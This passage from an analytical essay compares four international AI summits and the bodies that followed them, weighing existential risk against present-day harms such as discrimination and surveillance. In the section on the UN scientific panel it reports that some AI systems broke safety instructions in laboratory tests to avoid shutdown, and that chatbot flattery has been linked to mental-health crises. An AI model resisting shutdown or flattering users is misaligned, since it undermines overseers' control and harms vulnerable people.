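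Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital praised the foundation because many summits end in warm words and this one had created a funded institution. Others worried about who would control it, since Google and Salesforce were among its "core partners". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought its independence would depend on who sat on its board. Nyalleng Moorosi, a research fellow at DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, warned that even public AI might run on private companies' computers, under contracts that left ownership of public data unclear.

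Abeba Birhane, who had spoken at the AI and Society Forum, questioned the foundation's purpose. She argued that such projects mostly give the public more AI or give companies better data for their models. For people facing present-day harms, the transparency tools and the work on social effects matter most. Amnesty International gave up testing Telangana's program partly because of the cost. A foundation could help by paying for such tests, but it couldn't compel a company or a state to hand over its software.

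### The American speech and the two refusals

At Bletchley, Kamala Harris asked governments to treat harms to individuals as part of AI safety. Her successor as vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. He wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety.

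Parts of Vance's speech were close to the views of Bletchley's critics. According to Tasioulas and colleagues, Vance thought large established companies often ask for safety rules because the rules keep out competitors. Civil-society groups had made a similar argument about regulatory capture, but they wanted governments to write rules without letting the companies shape them, while Vance wanted fewer rules. He also promised a "pro-worker growth path" in which AI would raise wages and create jobs. Tasioulas and colleagues doubted this would happen without unions strong enough to influence how employers use AI and action against monopolies.

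According to the Oxford scholars' count, 57 states, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, along with bodies such as the United Nations and the European Commission. The United States and Britain refused, seemingly for nearly opposite reasons.

The American government did not explain why it declined to sign the statement, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity and diversity. If so, the language that pleased many rights groups was part of the reason the most important potential signatory did not sign.

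Britain said it agreed with much of the text but that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. In July 2025 Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same reasons to a member of the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what the British government disagreed with in the Paris statement. Tasioulas and colleagues attribute Britain's refusal to sign to a wish to stay close to Washington and a preference for lighter regulation, but Downing Street denied following the Trump administration. The official explanation is at least consistent with what Britain had signed before. In Seoul it had joined a plan to define severe risks from frontier AI, and the Paris statement contained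 no such plan. Both explanations could be true, and no published evidence shows how much each one mattered.

### Criticism from both sides

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, examined the programme as delegates were travelling to Paris and found that the main programme had no panels on discrimination or sustainability. Speakers from industry also notably outnumbered those from civil society. The EFF complained that the organisers treated chatbots and automated decision-making as one subject, which makes it easy to discuss AI's economic promise without asking who loses a job or a benefit because of a particular system.

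This criticism concerns the main programme. The wider summit did cover the environment and work, and officials had consulted unions beforehand. Even so, the lack of a panel on discrimination is striking, because the public had asked in an earlier consultation for more teaching about AI's biases.

AI safety advocates attacked the Paris declaration. After Transformer published a draft dated 30 January, Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI safety institute, said it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti of Control AI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Their objections also apply to the final text, which is almost identical to the draft. It omits the thresholds that governments had promised to propose by the time of the summit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in January that he expected human-level AI by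 2027, also complained that the summit had neglected severe risks.

Transformer, whose article focuses on catastrophic risk, added that the draft also did little about present-day harms, offering only observatories for energy and work. The rights groups and the safety campaigners disagreed about which dangers should top the agenda, but both complained about how little governments had agreed to do.

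Paris is a rough test of the distraction argument because the hosts had given existential risk so little room. Present-day harms gained a stream on work and some discussion of the environment, but discrimination got no panel in the main programme. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald in 2026 that the French had genuinely tried to gather views from around the world, but that the wish to promote national innovation and attract investment drove the agenda. This suggests that existential risk was neither the critics' only competitor nor the strongest. But much else had changed by 2025, including the American government, so existential risk may still have taken time from them at Bletchley.

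The complaint about who took part fits Paris as well as Bletchley, since companies had a large share of the places at both.

### Money and binding rules

Current AI had €400 million to spend over five years, or €80 million a year, by Tennison's figures. Just before the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and other AI projects, about 270 times Current AI's five-year total. The comparison is imperfect, because investors expect a financial return on a data centre, which a grant to study AI's effects on workers doesn't offer. But governments chose which figures to promote in Paris, and they helped to assemble about €200 billion in commitments for AI across Europe.

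Neither summit produced a binding rule on existential risk or present-day harms. The Paris summit produced a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, which Asians in Tech links to the summit's preparations, but the pledge gives dismissed workers no right to sue. Tennison now thinks Bletchley, which her organisation had criticised, came closest to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements for companies.

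European law moved the other way soon after the Paris summit. European leaders there had joined Vance in criticising red tape, although Macron also said that AI needed rules. The European Union then dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to get redress when AI systems violated their rights. For people like the suspended drivers or rejected borrowers, this loss mattered more in practice than anything the statement offered. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that people harmed by automated decisions can still use other laws, but she worried that the EU had justified the change as a way to encourage innovation. American businesses operating in Europe had criticised the directive, and no published evidence shows that the summit caused the decision. In the same weeks, Britain renamed its AI safety institute and dropped bias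 as a subject of its work.

South Korea's parliament did pass a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. In their 2024 statement, the six Korean groups had asked for a law with real force and criticised ministers for leaving penalties out of the bill then under discussion. The ministers had argued that heavy regulation could stifle industry. In *AI Governance and Information Rights*, a June 2026 interview from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a member of the coalition AI Civil Action complained that the government had excluded civil society from drafting the law and that the law still mainly supports the AI industry.

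## Did the New Delhi summit give present-day harms more room?

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. India admitted far more people than any earlier host, and critics spoke on some of the official panels. But the declaration that governments endorsed there contains nothing about discrimination or human rights, nor does it contain the word "risk". Existential risk had almost vanished from the official agenda. Investment and the spread of AI took up most of the space, and present-day harms got less than they had in Paris.

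### Themes and scale

The Indian government built the summit around the themes of People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups covered skills, inclusion, trusted AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, count delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government and over 300 exhibitors.

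The organisers recorded about 600,000 participants, many of whom probably came for the exhibition. In the Deccan Herald, Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data wrote that students had come by arrangement to increase attendance. The figure shows that the public could attend, but it doesn't measure how many could question a minister.

### The declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. They include China and Russia, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris.

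The signatories referred to "secure and trusted AI" instead of safety and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They mentioned workers only as people who need new skills, whereas the Paris signatories had also supported talks between employers, unions and governments. The New Delhi signatories also dropped the Paris promise to avoid market concentration.

Singh and colleagues treat the American and British endorsements as evidence that India had balanced rival approaches to AI. The wording suggests a simpler explanation, that the text was easy to endorse because it commits governments to nothing. "Voluntary" occurs ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives instead of promising anything. The text also omits "inclusive" and "diversity", words to which American officials had reportedly objected in Paris. In his New Delhi speech, Michael Kratsios,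 the White House science adviser, rejected centralised global oversight of AI.

A week of debate could not have changed the declaration much either. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials sent to European delegations on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, so anyone who wanted a sentence on surveillance or welfare had to secure it before the summit opened.

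### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, made two voluntary commitments. They would publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, and they would improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

The first could help unions, which have little information about how quickly AI is changing particular occupations, but the companies will choose what to publish. Neither commitment resembles the promise in Seoul to withhold a model whose risks a company could not control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not reach the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's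 AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, was more forgiving and thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

### The Indian government's case

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the summit that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India sees fortune. In the same speech, he asked for labels on AI-generated content and for AI that is safe for children (India's Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Outlook Business reports that he also wanted to give AI "an open sky" while keeping control of it, and warned that people must not become mere data points. Modi acknowledged present-day harms, but the declaration does not include his specific requests.

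The Indian government's main argument was about development. Earlier summits had focused on making the most powerful models safe, while India focused on bringing AI to people whom existing technology serves badly, such as patients of overstretched hospitals. One result was the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of projects that have brought measurable benefits. It describes what each project needed so that other countries can copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms that African countries with similar legal traditions are now trying out.

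Singh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to these aims, suggest that the Commons should also include "failure stories", accounts of projects that missed their goals or hurt people. This would help with present-day harms at little cost. An official considering buying software like Telangana's, which helped take food cards from eligible families, could then read about the harm to those families as well as the savings.

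India also argues that it does not need a separate AI law. Its November 2025 governance guidelines rely on existing statutes, including those against caste and disability discrimination, and put innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint". The Dutch fine on Uber and the Massachusetts lending settlement give this argument some support, since regulators in both cases used general laws. But in both cases a public authority investigated. The Indian guidelines recommend no independent oversight of AI in policing or welfare, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

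India did, however, make binding rules on one present-day harm. Ten days before the summit ended, it issued regulations on synthetic images, sound and video, to take effect on the closing day. Platforms must label such material, try to stop users from making sexual images of people without their consent, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Rights groups feared that platforms would delete lawful satire and journalism to be safe, and that officials could obtain a user's identity without going to a judge.

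### Who set the agenda, and who got in

Apar Gupta, founder of the New Delhi digital-rights group the Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the summit's 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Gupta found that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and that companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent. If no event falls into both groups, everyone else organised about a quarter.

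The programme included a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, but no session of similar rank for unions or human-rights defenders. Gupta also searched the session titles and found "innovation", "growth" and "scale" throughout, while "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the main plenaries. He calls this a rough analysis, and he published it the day before the summit began, so it covers organisers and titles but not what speakers said. Some speakers did discuss present-day harms. Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes a panel on whether India's public digital systems shut out disadvantaged people.

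Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, who had signed the civil-society guests' statement at Bletchley, praised the organisers for opening the summit to a wider public. But she said they had kept civil-society organisations out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit's dates also clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan.

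The Indian government accredited four of the seven events that the Global Network Initiative held before the summit, so civil society had better access to the preparations than at Bletchley, but not to the most important people at the summit itself. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), a coalition of digital-rights groups reported that the summit had not meaningfully taken up recommendations from grassroots organisations, including calls for independent oversight.

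### AI-enabled hate and surveillance in India

Before the summit, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, published *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a joint report on how Indian politicians and officials were using AI. It describes a video titled "No Mercy" that the Assam branch of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted about a week before the summit, which showed the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men. The party deleted the video after an outcry. An earlier AI-generated video from the same account, which warned that Assam would become 90 per cent Muslim if the party lost, had more than 4.6 million views, according to a petition to the Supreme Court.

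The two organisations also describe several official systems:

- Delhi's police acquired facial recognition to find missing children and later used it to identify protesters and suspects in riots.
- Maharashtra is developing a tool to pick out suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh by their speech. Its chief minister put the accuracy at 60 per cent and promised 100 per cent within months. Linguists doubt that such a tool can work, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali.
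- Since July 2025, pregnant women, new mothers and carers of small children have had to pass a face scan to collect food rations. Childcare workers say the app fails in poor light. Registration needs a code sent to a mobile phone, which many rural women do not have.
- In West Bengal, election officials admitted that software errors had contributed to notices asking voters to prove their right to be on the roll.

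The evidence varies in strength. The videos were public, and officials announced or admitted much of the rest. But the harm from the Maharashtra tool is a forecast, and the two organisations give no count of mothers who lost rations. They relied mostly on journalism and earlier studies and did not attempt a comprehensive survey.

These cases differ from the harms in the 2023 open letter in two ways. First, several involve products from frontier developers. Journalists found that Meta AI, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot would all produce images demonising Muslims on request, so the old argument for excluding present-day harms from a frontier AI summit, that they come from narrow software, no longer applies to all of them. Second, in several cases the host's own governing party or officials were responsible. A government has an obvious reason, unrelated to extinction risk, to keep its own conduct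 off the agenda.

Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty International, said the summit series had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for rights, and that strong participation by affected communities had been missing from New Delhi from the start. Her judgement on binding protections is accurate, since none of the four summits produced any.

### The argument from the global south

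Critics from Africa, Asia and Latin America complain that neither side of the Bletchley dispute began with the people and places that supply the AI industry. Supporters of the first summit worried about what future models might do, while the open letter concentrated on people assessed by software, such as drivers, borrowers and suspects.

The AI Now Institute and partners including the Aapti Institute made this argument in an essay published a month before the summit. Workers in poorer countries label the data that trains AI, and moderators there view violent and abusive material so that users elsewhere don't have to. Mines in the same countries supply minerals for the hardware, and data centres there use land, energy and water. Their governments offer companies large populations of users and their data, hoping for investment in return. Neither tighter rules on hiring software in London nor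 tests for dangerous capabilities would help a data labeller in Nairobi.

Critics also object to dependence on foreign technology. Nolan reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model has little recourse if the supplier raises the price or withdraws. India shows how hard this dependence is to escape. It subsidises computing power for local developers, but it has also given foreign cloud companies a tax break until 2047 for using Indian data centres. Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate its open payments network, which India presents as an alternative to Big Tech.

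Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, take the argument into philosophy by identifying two injustices. The first is cultural imposition, in which poorer countries have to live with systems and rules designed around Western values. The second is hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for people's experience going unrecognised because they had no part in shaping the shared concepts. On this view, even the choice of a "worst case" reflects somebody's culture, whether it is a machine that destroys the world in pursuit of its goal or permanent dependence on a few foreign companies.

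Gwagwa and Mollema call "AI colonialism" a metaphor and do not claim that exporting rules is outright colonialism. The caution is sensible, because the division between north and south, though informative, misses unequal power among and within southern countries. The AI Now Institute notes that India exports its own digital platforms to other poor countries, and India's own officials use facial recognition on its poor.

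Northern critics had also given these subjects some attention. Timnit Gebru and Chinasa Okolo both raised the treatment of workers in 2023. The Indian government took up the argument about access to computing power and models but left data labour out of the declaration, which describes access to AI as something to share and hardly mentions AI's harms.

### Four summits compared

The table sets the official texts and promises side by side. The counts of references to AI safety come from Singh and colleagues.

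| Summit | Attendance | References to AI safety | Present-day harms in the main text | Endorsers | Main voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 100 to 150 | 15 | Bias, fairness, privacy, human rights | 28 countries and the EU | Nine developers let governments test models for extreme risks |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders by video, ministers in person | 14 | Digital divides; no mention of bias | 10 countries and the EU | 16 companies set limits on severe risks |
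| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | 6 | Work, energy use, market concentration, disinformation | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and others | A pledge on trustworthy AI at work |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 recorded | 0 | Energy demand and the need for new skills | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 13 companies share usage data and test more languages |

Present-day harms did not steadily replace safety as references to it fell. They got more official attention in Paris, where governments took up work and the environment, and less in New Delhi. Bias is the clearest example, since governments named it in the Bletchley Declaration, the one most concerned with frontier risks, but in none of the main texts that followed.

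Investment got more attention at the summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges total $210 billion, but Reliance Industries spread its $110 billion over seven years and Adani Group has until 2035 to spend its $100 billion, so only part of that sum could arrive within two years. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argues that France and India both ran their summits as trade events. He had hoped the series would become more like the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate and build on earlier promises.

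The investment may itself cause harm. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most of these centres are in five of the country's most water-scarce urban areas. The summit responded with voluntary principles on efficiency.

### Was Bletchley the best of the four?

Tennison, whose organisation had criticised the Bletchley summit, now thinks it came closest to concrete commitments that place requirements on companies. She also credits it with bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics, though she calls it "undoubtedly an exclusive affair".

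Tennison's point about meeting face to face is the easier one to defend, because a small group in a room with ministers can have more influence than thousands of people in an exhibition hall. The few civil-society guests at Bletchley sat at roundtables with ministers and company leaders, and she sees their influence in the chair's summary of the discussions. Far more campaigners attended in New Delhi, but most of the audience was shut out of the programme on the day the leaders spoke, and she complains that the programme left no time for dialogue or dissent.

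The companies' promises at Bletchley were voluntary and could be abandoned at any time, so "requirements" is too strong a word for them. The Seoul commitments went further on paper. But the British government set up an institute with staff and a budget to carry out the testing, which gave the Bletchley agreement more practical weight than a promise alone.

The agreement also covered only extreme risks, not hiring software. Tennison's claim therefore supports the modest conclusion that governments got more out of companies when worried about catastrophe than when courting investment, though people dismissed by an algorithm gained little in either case.

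### Why four summits cannot prove a cause

The later summits count against a simple version of the distraction argument, which holds that governments will attend to present-day harms once existential risk is off the agenda. If that were true, New Delhi should have been the critics' best summit, but it was arguably their worst. Although one clear exception is enough to refute a general rule, four summits are far too few to show what caused the change.

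Between the first summit and the fourth, the American government turned against regulation, investment in AI soared and the number of endorsers more than tripled. Any of these changes could explain a weaker text; 90 countries, for example, will agree on less than 28 will. A host that wants foreign capital also has the same reason to play down bias as extinction. Both subjects may have faded because of that pressure, without either affecting the other.

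Each host also reacted to the summit before, so the summits were not independent trials. Critics can argue that Bletchley did lasting damage by establishing a format in which companies make voluntary promises to governments, and that later hosts kept this format after dropping the focus on future dangers. The AI Now Institute thinks voluntary regimes give an illusion of progress. But it also observes that Bletchley's attention to future dangers provoked a heated debate about existing harms, so the summit may have helped its critics by giving them something to argue against.

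The New Delhi programme had 793 public events, so sessions on food rations did not have to displace sessions on loss of control. Time with heads of government was much scarcer, and on 19 February company executives were in the room with them while most civil-society organisations were not.

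## How has the dispute shaped international AI institutions?

The summits led to several bodies that keep working between meetings. Governments set up the first, the AI safety institutes, mainly to address severe risks from frontier AI. Rights groups have had more influence at the United Nations, where any accredited organisation can take part but nobody can order a company to change its product. Binding law covers both severe risks and present-day harms, although in 2026 the European Union postponed its main rules on hiring, lending and welfare software.

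### The safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit by turning Ian Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent body. The government asked it to test advanced models, research their safety, and share information with other governments and researchers, but did not make it a regulator. Its first testing plan covered capabilities that could help attackers, the security of the models themselves, loss of control, and societal impacts, including biased outputs, manipulation, privacy and effects on democracy. The institute's remit was therefore wider than the summit's main agenda.

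Critics still feared a purely technical programme. The civil-society guests at Bletchley had asked for research in the places where people use AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that laboratory tests of a model reveal little about its effects inside a particular product. For example, testers may find that a chatbot gives less ambitious career advice to users who seem working class, but they would have to visit a job centre to learn whether advisers rely on the chatbot. Companies also gave the AI Safety Institute access voluntarily, so they could decide what it examined.

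On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team shared with the Home Office would study criminal uses of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion of bias from the institute's work.

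The government kept harms caused by criminals and hostile states in scope and dropped discrimination, where the wrongdoer is often an employer, a lender or a public body. Criminals were already using AI for fraud and abuse images, so the government was not simply choosing future harms over present ones. Some research on social effects continued. In December 2025 the institute reported that about a third of the British people it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Work on loss of control also continued, with a £15 million fund for research on making AI follow human intentions.

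Kamala Harris announced an American institute, part of the national standards agency NIST, in her London speech during the Bletchley summit. In March 2025 NIST dropped fairness and "responsible AI" from the work it asked of outside research partners and told them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included testing for cyber and biological threats and guarding American companies against foreign regulation.

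CAISI still examines frontier models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June created a separate scheme in which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Three security and finance agencies lead the scheme, and NIST only advises. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

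The international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. One of its first priorities was synthetic content, which includes faked sexual images. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

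"Safety" therefore disappeared from all three names, but tests for weapons and cyber-attacks continued. Britain and the United States dropped bias as a priority. The timing suggests that fear of extinction was not the cause, because both governments made the change while moving away from the language of existential risk and towards growth and national security. At a Brookings discussion in July 2026, participants generally agreed that governments also need independent evaluators outside the institutes and more data from real use, much the same things the Bletchley guests had asked for.

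### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. For the second, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. But Bengio and colleagues explain that the writers had full control of the content. The review makes no policy recommendations.

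Both editions cover only general-purpose AI, so a program like Telangana's, which matches welfare records, is outside their scope. They sort risks by cause instead of by when they occur, using three categories: malicious use, where someone uses AI to do harm; malfunctions, where the AI itself fails; and systemic risks, which come from AI's spread through society.

| Group of risks | Sections in the 2025 edition | Sections in the 2026 edition |
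|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber-attacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyber-attacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output; bias; loss of control | Unreliable output; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global research divide; market concentration; the environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

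The International AI Safety Report avoids the Bletchley dispute by putting faked sexual images and biological weapons in the same group of risks. Within the first two groups, the sections run roughly from established harms to less certain ones. The 2025 edition also listed scams, abuse images, biased output and privacy violations among the well-established harms.

The 2026 edition is narrower and no longer has separate sections on bias, privacy, the environment, copyright or market concentration. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes its focus on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. That scope explains the omissions, since discrimination by software is neither new nor confined to such systems. Even with this narrower scope, the edition includes growing evidence that AI is already causing harm in the real world, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources stresses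 in *International AI safety report 2026*.

Critics of the Bletchley agenda helped write or advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who both signed the guests' statement, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Ben Bucknall, who have each argued that present-day harms can add to existential risk. The Australian contributors included Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy, and Good Ancestors Policy, which works on catastrophic risks.

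No published record credits any of these people with the order of the risks. The 2025 edition gave five of the critics' subjects a section each, as one would expect if they had influenced it. If they did, their influence did not last, since those sections disappeared while Nelson and Schaake were still contributors.

### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss it. Countries disagreed about how independent the panel should be from governments. Developing countries wanted states to help guide it and to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Countries agreed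 much more broadly that the panel should be independent of technology companies.

The panel's 40 members come from all regions of the world, and its co-chairs come from different sides of the debate about harms. Bengio is best known in this field for his warnings about loss of control. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, won the Nobel Peace Prize for work that included exposing how social media spread disinformation. In an interview before the first Dialogue (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned of an "information Armageddon" that was already under way.

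The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The summary's section on risk first covers existing harms: child sexual abuse material, deepfakes aimed mostly at women, chatbots whose flattery researchers have linked to severe mental-health crises and deaths, and cyber-attacks by criminals using AI. The panel then turns to catastrophic outcomes, under the words "looking ahead". It warns that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

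The panel largely agrees with the critics of Bletchley about the power of companies. It reports that the private sector produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that companies design most of the safety tests that their own products have to pass. It concludes that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, the public mostly depends on "developer goodwill". The guests at Bletchley had made the same comparison with medicines and aircraft. The panel also warns that such concentrated power could lead to regulatory capture.

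In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) complain that the panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treated the harms of existing systems thinly. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but they think the panel should explain how it chose and ranked its subjects.

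This complaint is unfair if judged by the order of the panel's summary, but stronger if judged by scope and detail. The panel focuses on general-purpose AI, so it gives little attention to most of the hiring, lending and welfare systems in the open letter. Its finding on AI's unequal effects includes one sentence on discriminatory decisions, while the panel lists six separate problems with testing advanced models. However, another of its eight main findings concerns human rights, including those of children.

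Tucker and colleagues also examine the panel's funding. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune, paid for it, but the panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions or its members' outside interests. The researchers say this is not evidence of capture and ask for full disclosure and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. Their argument is a more careful version of the one campaigners made in 2023 against the advisers to Britain's taskforce. One of the five researchers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

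The American writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio has a different objection. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's wording hides the role of companies. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards objectives set by humans. The panel's definition mentions neither humans nor objectives, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". The panel also wrote that chatbots had developed sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. In Salvaggio's view, companies' training methods had strengthened the habit and executives had released the products anyway.

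His example matters because a regulator can restrict a training method but can't punish a chatbot. He is less convincing when he traces the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, since by his own account the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. The panel also did not leave the companies out altogether, as it states that many decisions about data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

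### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state could attend, unlike at Bletchley, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Attendance figures from organisers and observers range from 2,200 to about 4,000. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, but no senior politician.

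Non-governmental organisations could register for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance if the UN accredited them. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains that individuals could not attend in a purely personal capacity. A driver dismissed by an app would therefore have needed a union or charity to register her. Organisations could also send written comments during six months of consultation. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), an assessment from the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than 1,500 submissions arrived, over half of them from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

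Governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Those groups were not necessarily prioritizing extinction risk, because the theme they ranked, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covers biased welfare software as well as superintelligence.

In its April submission, Global Partners Digital (2026), a British rights organisation, asked for a short agenda covering bans on unacceptable uses, standards for human oversight, and checks on human-rights effects throughout an AI system's life. It gave mass surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions as examples of harms that weak regulation had allowed to spread.

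After the Dialogue, five coalitions of campaign groups published joint requests in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked governments to assess AI systems' effects on rights and the environment before using them, and to let people challenge automated decisions within a clear time limit. They also wanted systems used in courts, clinics and welfare offices to perform acceptably for each demographic group. Such a rule might have stopped British police from running face searches at a setting that produced far more false matches for Black women than for white people.

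The coalitions also listed uses that governments should ban or suspend:

- mass surveillance through biometrics, such as face recognition;
- social scoring that leads to people being treated badly;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- AI that enables lethal force, or selects targets without meaningful human control;
- AI that gives significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

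The last item was on the main agenda at Bletchley, and rights groups now present it as a human-rights matter alongside surveillance.

Their complaints about participation were milder than in 2023. They called the Dialogue an important start but said too few women and Indigenous people took part, and campaigners had little chance to speak directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, more speaking roles in the main hall, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted stronger links between the Dialogue and the AI summits.

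The official outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw growing agreement on four points: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and international cooperation. None of these points bans anything or places a duty on companies. They explicitly mention human rights and children, but not frontier models or catastrophic risk.

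In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to verify them, according to a co-chair quoted in a UN transcript.

Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with bringing the complaints of grassroots groups into a high-level meeting of governments. But they think most of the harms it discussed were already well documented, and that the UN cannot make anyone act on them. They also found that discussion of domestic surveillance and AI in war was largely missing. Both are used mainly by governments, which also ran the meeting.

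The companies, meanwhile, gained a new forum within the UN system, the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as having roughly 44 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other firms. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

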